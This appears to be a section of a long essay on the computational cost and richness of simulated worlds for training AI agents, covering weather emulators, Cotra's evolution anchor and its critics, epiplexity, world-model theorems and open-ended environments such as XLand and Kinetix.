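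Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. The savings reported in operational use are smaller. Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, reports that the American weather agency's new model makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources its physics-based counterpart uses, or about 300 times less. That figure excludes the computation for training, and the training data came mostly from older physics models. An emulator therefore needs less computation per step but more computation and data to build. Weather is an unusually favourable case because public agencies had already paid for the data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather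 Forecasts is now trying to reduce this dependence on physics models. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, without first using a physics model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere.

A world's weather has become cheap to simulate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) used a little over 6,000 H100-hours to run two neural models on 125 tropical cyclones, with 50 global 15-day forecasts per model for each storm. Each forecast took about half an H100-hour, or $1.50 at $3 an hour.

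The main weakness of emulators is predicting events more extreme than any in their training data. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, after removing every sample in which the lowest pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including the cyclones of Category 3 and above. The model then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all of which had reached pressures below 970 hectopascals. In its forecasts, the storms stopped strengthening at around 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

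A second version was also trained without a quarter of the samples, but that quarter was chosen at random. It forecast the strong storms fairly well, so the shortage of data didn't cause the problem. Both versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have had no warning.

The model did better if its training data included similar storms from somewhere else. Versions trained without strong cyclones in the Atlantic, or without those in the western Pacific, could still forecast some of the missing storms. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, presumably because they work differently. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines GraphCast's success with Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which may be another case of a model applying what it learned from other regions.

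The same weakness appears with naturally occurring records, not only when storms are removed on purpose. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind from 2020. GraphCast and two other neural models had larger errors on these records than the leading physics-based model at nearly all forecast lengths, although most of the neural models were better on average weather. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if each model's forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data.

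More recent systems are much better but haven't fully solved this problem. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one, predicted storm locations better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they compared, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model, trained partly on a database of historical cyclones, that predicts both the tracks and the intensity of cyclones about a day further ahead than leading operational models. This is strong evidence that predicting storm intensity doesn't require very fine grids. But the model's test storms, from 2023 to 2025, weren't chosen for being stronger than those in its training data, so we can't tell from the results whether the ceiling is gone.

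This weakness matters more for a training world than for a routine weather forecast, because one of the best reasons to use a simulator is to practise rare accidents. An agent that practised in an emulator might learn that storms never exceed a certain strength. The most promising remedy is probably to run physics simulations of selected extreme cases and add them to the emulator's training data. FourCastNet's partial success across oceans suggests that these cases wouldn't have to cover every place if they covered every mechanism.

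### Do the minds cost more than their world?

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), the AI writer Jake Cannell proposes raising artificial agents in closed simulated worlds. He claims that such a world needs little computation compared with the minds in it. He wants a simulator that computes only what agents observe, in only as much detail as they need. The computation required would stay nearly constant as the world grew more complex, and would rise at most in proportion to the number of observers. The nested boxes described above show that this is possible for some physics, but Cannell presents it as a requirement for a future simulator. He also wants a neural network that can approximate anything from a cubic millimetre for a millisecond to a planet for a million years, which is far beyond what the weather emulators can do.

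Cannell estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a thirty-year upbringing takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. A current games console can do about 10¹³ FLOP per second. If each agent needed a whole console to compute its surroundings, the world would add 0.1% to the computation needed for the mind. With Bostrom's lowest figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, it would add 10%. But simulating every eddy in one cubic metre of moving air takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per simulated second, thirty times Cannell's estimate for the brain. Cannell's claim is therefore plausible if the world has the physics of a video game, but false if its physics is much finer.

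He expects to begin with low-technology worlds, set in the past or in a fantasy where magic replaces technology. These worlds leave out computers and laboratories, which require precise simulation, and the designer can write rules of magic that take little computation to run. An agent could still learn to plan, experiment and cooperate there, but it would have to learn engineering somewhere else.

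In *Blog post review*, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey is fairly confident that toy worlds can be rich enough to train a human-level AI, and he agrees that most of the computation would go to the other agents. His biggest concern is that developers won't have enough computation for a realistic environment if they also want to see how the AI will behave in reality. Computing details on demand doesn't settle this, because developers would still have to work out how many other agents the AI has to meet. A village might be enough to study how the AI treats its neighbours, but not how it treats outsiders. Developers would also need to run the simulation many times, and McCluskey thinks the cost would probably make the approach uncompetitive.

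By Cannell's figures, the size of the population greatly affects the cost. Raising 150 human-sized minds for thirty years would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the computation used to train Grok 4. A town of 10,000 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or about $100 billion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cannell would have the agents share most of their memory, so that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run between 100 and 1,000 of them in real time. Sharing memory uses the chips more efficiently, but each agent still needs computation to make its own decisions. McCluskey expects the other inhabitants to be less capable than humans, though more capable than the characters in current games. If each needed only a hundredth of the computation of a human-sized mind, the town would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within reach of the largest developers.

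## The cost of rerunning evolution

Evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence without copying from something already intelligent. It used no recorded data, only animals acting in a rich world, so many people treat the computation needed to repeat it as an upper limit for training a general agent in simulation. The best-known estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP, but that covers only the animals' brains, and nobody has a good estimate of how much computation simulating their world would add.

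### Counting the brains

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Because nobody knew how much computation this would take, she made several guesses based on biology and worked out when growth in available computation would reach them (Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). The highest guess, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

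Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. To estimate how much computation brains did in each of those seconds, she uses nematodes, a group of tiny and extremely numerous worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time. One well-studied species has some 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she assumes that each worm's nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵. Today's seven billion humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, do nearly as much between them, but for most of evolutionary history there were no humans at all. She therefore takes the worms' total as the average for the whole period:

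10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

That is 200 trillion Grok 4 training runs.

Cotra says she spent less time on this guess than on any other, and she gives it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. She thinks engineers could easily improve on nature, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of which animals are fittest. But she may also have left out important computation. For example, simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She leaves the estimate at 10⁴¹ partly because the first error would make it too high and the second would make it too low.

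Her formula has no term for simulating the world the animals live in. She expects "running the environment to be substantially cheaper computationally than running the agent". This is clearly true of an AI that only reads text, since supplying the text takes almost no computation. For video games, she thinks the agent and the game engine use roughly similar amounts of computation, and that larger agents could still play the same games better. She is less sure about worlds with complex physics or other creatures, which rerunning evolution would seem to require.

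### Adding the world

In August 2022, the forecaster Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that nobody can compute what a neuron does without also computing the stimuli that reach it. Even a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere accepts Cotra's count of the brains and thinks a full rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans, but he disputes her estimate of the computation required.

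He doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, so he gives a very wide range. The low end is the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The high end is a whole planet with a complex atmosphere, which might be far beyond any current supercomputer. Running one copy of Minecraft for 10¹⁶ seconds would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the brains. But running a separate copy for each of the 10²¹ worms would use 50 million times as much computation as all the brains.

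Simulating the world exactly could require far more compute. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a blogger's estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating life atom by atom. They think this is too low because it allows only one FLOP per atom per second. The molecular method that gave 10⁴¹ FLOP for a second of a gram of water needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP per atom per second, which would raise the total to 10⁷⁸. They doubt that evolution needs this much detail, as does nearly everyone else in the debate.

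### A graphics card for every square

One reader replied to Sempere by asking what kind of world would fit within Cotra's estimate. If simulating the brains takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, simulating the world can take another 4 × 10²⁴ and the total will still round to 10²⁵. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so this allows 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per square metre, or nearly 10¹² for every 10-metre square. A good graphics card can do about that much, and the reader thought it would probably be enough for detailed physics. A smaller planet with more habitable land would need less, and so would a program that concentrated its computation where the animals were.

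Dividing the same budget among worms gives each only 4,000 FLOP/s. The reader calculated that giving every worm even a modest graphics card would increase the budget by about seven orders of magnitude. But he thought the worms probably didn't matter much, and that one card per human-sized creature was a better estimate.

The table compares these options with the 10²⁵ FLOP/s needed for the brains. The last row is a further calculation based on about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes, which aren't in Cotra's total because they have no neurons.

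| What gets its own computation | Number | FLOP/s for each | Total, relative to the brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-metre squares of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 |
| Human-sized creatures | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 0.001 |
| Worms | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ | 10,000,000 |
| Bacteria and similar microbes | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 500,000 |

Whether the environment takes more computation than the agents therefore depends mostly on which agents are simulated. A human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, uses a thousand times as much computation as a 10¹² FLOP/s graphics card. A worm's nervous system uses so little that almost any environment would take more. Cotra's assumption is plausible for large brains but doubtful for worms, and by her estimates worms account for most of the computation.

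It would also be inconsistent to count the worms' brains but ignore their surroundings. Leaving out both would lower the estimate for the brains too. Before farming there were fewer than ten million humans, whose brains together did at most 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. Including other large animals would raise this figure, but without the worms it would no longer be an estimate of what evolution did.

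Perhaps 4,000 FLOP/s per worm is enough. Simulating a pole on a cart takes about a hundred operations per step, so the budget would cover 40 such steps per second. A program could track a few numbers, such as the smell of food and the temperature nearby, but it couldn't compute how soil and water move around the worm. We can't tell from the budget whether selection in such a simple world would ever produce anything more intelligent than a worm.

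### Objections to the budget

Other readers pointed out that animals, water and fire cross from one square of the planet to the next, so the computers have to exchange information at every step. Sealing off each square would avoid this, but then no species could spread and no predator could arrive from elsewhere. Concentrating the computation near the animals brings back the problem of keeping the world consistent when they return to a place.

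Time may be a more serious problem than total computation. More computers can simulate more animals at once, but each generation must still be simulated after the one before it. Suppose the world advances by a hundredth of a second per step, and the computers need only a microsecond to calculate each step and exchange the results. The simulation would run 10,000 times faster than life, which is extremely optimistic, but 600 million years would still take 60,000 years. The reader who proposed the budget left out running time because he meant it as a thought experiment, and later accepted that delays could stretch the computation to decades or more. A practical rerun would need less computation per step, and also far fewer generations or much shorter lives.

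Another objection is that simulators may improve more slowly than learning algorithms, which Cotra's forecast assumes will keep becoming more efficient. If the world and the brains each take half of the computation, cutting the brains' share by a factor of ten reduces the total by only 45%. This objection is weaker if the algorithms improve by learning from fewer steps, because then the world has to run for fewer steps too.

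How much this matters depends on how one uses the anchor. The reader treated it as a loose upper bound and thought that even six extra orders of magnitude would barely change his forecasts. But it matters a great deal to someone who expects AI to arrive, at the latest, when rerunning evolution becomes affordable. If computation keeps getting cheaper by the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports, needing a graphics card for every worm would delay that date by about 40 years.

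### How fine an atmosphere would the brains' budget buy?

Sempere mentions a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that can do 60 petaFLOP/s, or 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He didn't know how fine its grid was, but global weather models commonly use cells about 10 kilometres wide. A rough calculation can assume that simulating the atmosphere at that resolution in real time needs the whole machine.

The brains take 170 million times as much computation as the machine provides. If the vertical layers stay the same, computation grows as the third power of the refinement, so that much computation could run a grid with cells 550 times narrower, or 18 metres wide. If the layers become thinner too, computation grows as the fourth power, and the cells can be only 110 times narrower, or about 90 metres wide. A uniform grid with cells somewhere between these widths would therefore take as much computation as all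 the brains.

This is probably too pessimistic, because weather computers run much faster than real time. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a global simulation on Japan's Earth Simulator that needed about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to simulate a day, or 5 × 10¹¹ per simulated second. If it also used cells about 10 kilometres wide, the compute budget for the brains would allow cells between 40 centimetres and 5 metres wide. These figures are rough because the calculation ignores any extra equations that a finer model would need.

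So an atmosphere that large animals would find fairly realistic seems to fit within Cotra's total. But a detailed atmosphere would be of little use to a typical nematode, which is about a millimetre long and lives in soil, in water or inside another animal.

### Limits based on energy

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take in 2023, as part of a mentorship programme, but made little progress. They spent about five hours trying to extrapolate from existing simulators to the Earth's history, and 15 more looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence. They considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes and other organisms that strongly influenced human evolution. They could also have made the planet smaller or skipped long periods in which little changed. They saw that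 each such simplification would replace the actual history of evolution with a guess about what intelligence might have required to evolve, which defeats the purpose of using evolution as an anchor.

They instead used an approach proposed by Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of energy from the Sun each year. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and therefore the maximum number of bits this sunlight could erase. Erdil then greatly reduced this number, partly because living things use much more than the minimum energy and most sunlight never drives any computation. His final estimate was about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

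Ahuja and Schmidt use the energy that humans need for each FLOP instead of Landauer's minimum. They reason that the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule used by a brain. This gives a maximum of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for all of evolution if they count only the brain's own energy, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ if they count everything a person eats.

These limits are weak evidence for Cotra's estimate, although they seem to confirm it. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight Earth absorbs in a billion years would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, over three million times the higher limit. The published figures must therefore depend on much lower inputs than their description suggests. Until the difference is explained, it would be a mistake to treat 10⁴⁰ or so as a ceiling.

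Even a correct calculation of this kind would reveal little about what simulating the environment requires. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. A gram of water sitting in a glass uses no energy, but simulating its molecules for one second takes as much computation as all the brains in Cotra's estimate.

### How much could engineers save?

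*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) made a similar estimate based on insects eight years before Cotra. Shulman and Bostrom generously assume that each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, and multiply the total by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. The computation each neuron needs depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that.

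They calculate that running a billion years of this in one year would need a computer that does between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because the least demanding models they mention, at about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, would give 10³⁴. With that correction, the whole run would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below this range.

However, Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to need far less computation than evolution, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites adapted to each other for hundreds of millions of years. Selection often worked against larger brains, which use more energy and take longer to mature. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, whereas a program could learn to avoid them. Engineers could set gradually harder intelligence tests and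 intervene when a population stopped improving.

They say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP, saving five orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Saving ten would leave 10³¹, or about $10 trillion. It would take a saving of 14 to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP that a large company might now buy. Saving 25 would leave 10¹⁶, which a games console can do in under 20 minutes. That estimate can't be right, because hobbyists would have evolved a human-level intelligence by now if it were. But starting from 3 × 10⁵¹, the same saving would leave 3 × 10²⁶, a little less than the Grok 4 training run.

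Shulman and Bostrom also think the environment could be much simpler than nature. Testing an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime, and an artificial world could reward abstract reasoning instead of quick reactions or sharp eyesight. Letting the evolving programs control robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate physics, but they reject this option because important stages of evolution might take millions of years at the speed of real life.

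These arguments make it unlikely that the best training world is a copy of the ancient Earth, but they don't show how simple that world could be. They also weaken the appeal to evolution, because we know only that intelligence can evolve in the world Earth provided. Each simplification makes success less certain, so failed attempts may use up part of the saving.

### Was the Earth lucky?

A single rerun might fail even if it copied the Earth perfectly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, because nobody could observe the failures. If the Earth was that lucky, knowing the computation needed to simulate one history would barely help us estimate how much is needed to produce intelligence reliably. If one attempt in a thousand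 succeeds, the expected computation is 10⁴⁴ FLOP, a thousand times the 10⁴¹ FLOP for a single run.

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Suppose that ten people exist if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. She starts by considering heads and tails equally likely. If she then learns that her room number is ten or lower, she should be about 99% confident of heads, since only 1% of the larger group would have such a number. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that she exists already makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that her room number is ten or lower cancels this, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

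The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. Many people find it suspicious that one could learn so much about biology from merely existing. By the same reasoning, anyone who thought there was even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist would have to be certain that they do.

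Our existence required each of our abilities to evolve only once, so under the Self-Sampling Assumption we have to look for abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became very clever after their ancestors separated from ours. This makes it less likely that complex learning required extraordinary luck, at least in animals that already had neurons. But neurons evolved only once, and so did human-level intelligence, so either could have been a rare accident.

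Erdil thinks that a correction for luck would add at most six orders of magnitude, and perhaps none. His reasoning, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, uses the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which a few very unlikely steps must happen before any civilisation can arise. On average, the last of these steps would have happened about 300 million years ago. If every ability that matters for general intelligence emerged within the past ten million years, none of them required an unlikely step. That assumption seems too optimistic, since neurons, learning and memory are all far older. The limit of six orders of magnitude also depends heavily on Hanson's model, so the correction could be larger.

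### What the estimate can still tell us

When Epoch AI summarised Cotra's report in 2022, it noted that Google's language model PaLM had used 17 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. Grok 4 used about 14 orders of magnitude less. Such models can write programs, explain scientific papers and converse in dozens of languages, so broad abilities don't require the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is consistent with Cotra's view. She was estimating the computation needed for AI that would transform the economy, and thought it would probably take less than evolution had used.

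However, these models learned mostly from human writing, not in a simulated world. Using that writing saves the developer from repeating the computation that produced it, just as scanning a real forest saves simulating its growth. The models' success is strong evidence that copying from humans takes less computation than rerunning evolution from worms, but it provides very little evidence about how much computation a simulated world would need to produce intelligence without human data.

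The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is still a useful warning for a project that does want to start from nothing. Even if simulating the world took no compute and the Earth wasn't lucky to evolve intelligence, the project would have to be about 100 trillion times more efficient than nature to be practical. The estimate is too uncertain to serve as an upper limit, because simulating small animals' surroundings and running failed attempts could each add many orders of magnitude.

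Simulating animals with small brains, such as worms, in detailed surroundings is an expensive way to produce intelligence, because most of the computation goes to the surroundings. A developer who starts with a model trained on human data can skip the worms, and that model is large enough that simulating a fairly detailed world may add little to the computation needed for each step.

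## How complex a world must be to teach general abilities

A fairly detailed world may be practical to simulate if the agent is large, but the designer still has to decide which details would teach the agent anything. Nobody has a formula for this, though recent theory narrows the choice somewhat, and a few experiments have varied a world's complexity and measured what the agents learned.

### Worlds that a learner can't exhaust

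An agent can run out of things to learn in a small world. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so an agent can store the best move for each one and stop learning. According to the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, the real world is far too large for any agent to do this. The agent has to rely on approximations and keep revising them as its situation changes, much as a courier forgets old roadworks while learning about new ones.

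In most simulations, the agent runs outside the world, so developers can enlarge it until it outgrows that world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead treat the agent as part of the world in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. One suitable world is an infinite Game of Life grid, which can run any program if its cells start in the right pattern. The agent is a finite patch of cells, and the surrounding cells carry its observations and actions. The rest of the grid is always larger than the patch, and some sequences of behaviour will always be too complicated for the agent to produce.

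They propose a score for such an agent, called interactivity. It measures how much the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions shrinks when the program is given a record of the agent's past. The score is low for an agent that always does the same thing, because its future is simple, and for one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but learnable. They prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity. For a more practical version of the score, they also prove that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

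The experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues needs no world, because the agent observes only its own actions. Networks with only linear layers kept producing new patterns that they could learn to predict, and deeper networks did this better. A network with the usual nonlinear layers ended up producing actions with no predictable structure. So a learner can create novelty without a simulated environment, but nothing in these patterns would help it to cook or write a program. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between their score and adaptability speculative. The practical lesson for a designer is probably just that an agent that keeps growing may stop learning from a world of fixed size.

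### Structure that a limited learner can extract

A world can keep producing new data and still teach an agent nothing. Random static on a screen never repeats, but an agent that watches it for a year will predict the next frame no better than on the first day. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate learnable structure from such noise.

Suppose a learner has to describe some data X with the help of a program P that predicts it, and the program must run within a time limit T. The full description has a length of

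|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of extra bits needed to specify what the program failed to predict. The learner picks the program that makes the total as small as possible. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Static has enormous entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that treats every frame as equally likely. A row of alternating black and white squares has little of either.

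Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. For their simplest estimate of epiplexity, they plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small if the network learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time.

Epiplexity differs from logical depth. A list of answers to hash puzzles is logically deep because it takes an enormous amount of computation to produce, but it looks random to a learner that can't run the searches, so it has almost no epiplexity. Using more computation to simulate a world therefore doesn't necessarily make it more instructive.

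Conversely, a world that takes very little computation to simulate can have plenty of structure to learn. A learner with too little computation to rerun the world's program needs shortcuts. In the Game of Life, for example, it can learn how gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, usually move and collide, instead of recomputing every cell. Older theories of information seem to rule this out, because they hold that a fixed program can't add meaningful information to the data it processes, but they assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could rerun the program.

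Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are even simpler than the Game of Life. Each world is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Language models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset for each rule contained 100 million tokens.

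| Rule | Behaviour | What the language model did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repetitive | Learned it almost at once |
| 30 | Apparently random | Made no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Kept improving with more computation |

All three rules require 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates per example, so the differences came entirely from the choice of rule. An ordinary laptop could compute the updates for a whole dataset in seconds or minutes.

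The theory behind these results is still limited. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is a very slow rate. The case that a world can take little compute to simulate and still teach a lot therefore depends on measurements like those in the table. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data will be useful for any other task.

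*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained separate language models on different cellular automata, then tested them on simple reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on very regular or very chaotic ones. What the models learned in these abstract worlds apparently helped them learn unrelated tasks, but they still needed training on examples of each one.

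How much structure a learner can extract also depends on how much computation it has. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format was harder to predict but taught the models more structure, except at small computation budgets, where the difference disappeared. Adding complexity to a world may similarly teach an agent nothing more until the agent is large enough to use it.

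### What a capable agent must know about its world

Besides epiplexity, which measures how much there is to learn, a designer wants to know what a capable agent has to learn. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of long tasks unless it has learned how its environment works.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability of success. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

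√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a drawer sometimes sticks, and a robot can aim to open it either on more than 30 of its next 50 pulls or on 30 or fewer. The robot has to commit to one of these aims with its first action. A competent robot will usually choose the more likely result, so an observer can infer how often the drawer opens by changing the number 30 and noting where the robot switches.

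For an agent that handles 51 subgoals with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is at most about 0.11. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the transition happens once in a thousand attempts, the error can be 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true probability would take goals with over 200,000 subgoals. An agent can therefore do well on ordinary tasks while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents, so a designer who wants the agent to understand such accidents should probably make them common in training.

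The result depends on long tasks. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. So an agent trained only on short tasks may learn little about how its world works, even if that world is detailed.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training experience could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and shows that less general agents already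 have enough information.

The theorem counts an agent as general if it can achieve many goals in one environment, and that environment can have just 20 states, so the theorem doesn't imply that general intelligence requires a complex training world. The agent's knowledge is also about its training environment, so competence in a simulated kitchen where nothing can burn is no evidence that the agent understands fire. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, including knowledge of which variables cause which.

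### Worlds that generate their own tasks

If adapting to new environments is harder than pursuing new goals, one response is to train the agent in many environments. DeepMind's XLand (2021) did this with a program that generated three-dimensional landscapes, objects and games. The physics was simple, and the games combined basic conditions, such as holding one object or staying near another. The training process filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that moment. The resulting agents could play many games they had never seen, often by moving objects around until they met the goal.

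DeepMind trained AdA, an agent it presented in 2023, in a later version of XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent had a memory and several attempts at each task, so it could discover a rule in one attempt and use it in the next. On new tasks of this kind, it improved about as quickly as human players.

*Kinetix* (2024) uses two-dimensional physics with shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal of every task is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on how the shapes are arranged, this may require the agent to walk, throw or balance. An agent trained on randomly generated tasks could solve some human-designed tasks without practicing on them first. It also learned others faster than an agent that started from scratch.

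All three projects created variety by rearranging the same simple parts, which added little design work or computation per step. The agent still spends steps on tasks that turn out to be trivial or impossible, so choosing tasks of the right difficulty is very useful.

However, a million arrangements of the same parts still follow the same laws. An agent that can solve any Kinetix puzzle may know a great deal about levers but has no experience of liquids, deception or prices. These experiments are good evidence that varied training produces abilities that carry over within a family of worlds, but much weaker evidence that the abilities extend beyond it.

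### What changes as the world gets larger

Evolution had no designer to choose its tasks. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds in which agents get no reward. They live on a grid and must collect water, energy and biomass, the material needed for offspring. An agent that has gathered enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the copy's neural network. The networks have no memory and about 22,000 parameters, roughly three times the number of connections in a nematode's nervous system.

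One of these worlds is a beach. Early agents wander from the water onto dry land, can't find their way back and die of thirst. Their biomass stays on land, so the water gradually runs out of it and the population shrinks. An agent that learned to walk inland, eat and return would find plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues counted a population as having learned this if the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. The table shows the results for agents with a compass, in four runs of up to two million steps at each size.

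| Size of the grid | Starting population | Runs with inland foraging | Runs that ended in extinction | Hours for a full run on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 10.1 |

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds succeed more often only because they contain more agents, which together get more chances to discover something. They compared four worlds of 512 × 512 cells with 64 worlds of 128 × 128, keeping the total area, starting resources and starting population the same. All four large populations learned to forage inland and survived. In the small worlds, many populations died out and foraging was unreliable. The researchers suggest that a successful mutation takes longer to spread across a large world, so different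 strategies can survive side by side. In worlds of the same size, a bigger starting population made no clear difference, because each population soon grew or shrank to what the food supply could support.

World size also affected which networks could succeed. Agents with a larger, three-layer network went extinct in half of the runs on the 256 × 256 beach but survived and foraged inland in every run at 512 × 512. This fits the idea that a larger learner needs a larger world, although each setting had only four runs.

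The compass has only four possible readings, or two bits of information, yet it mattered more than a large increase in area. In a bigger set of 192 runs, populations discovered inland foraging at about six times the rate in worlds with 16 times the area, and at about 35 times the rate if they had a compass. Without a compass, all populations on grids up to 512 × 512 eventually died out.

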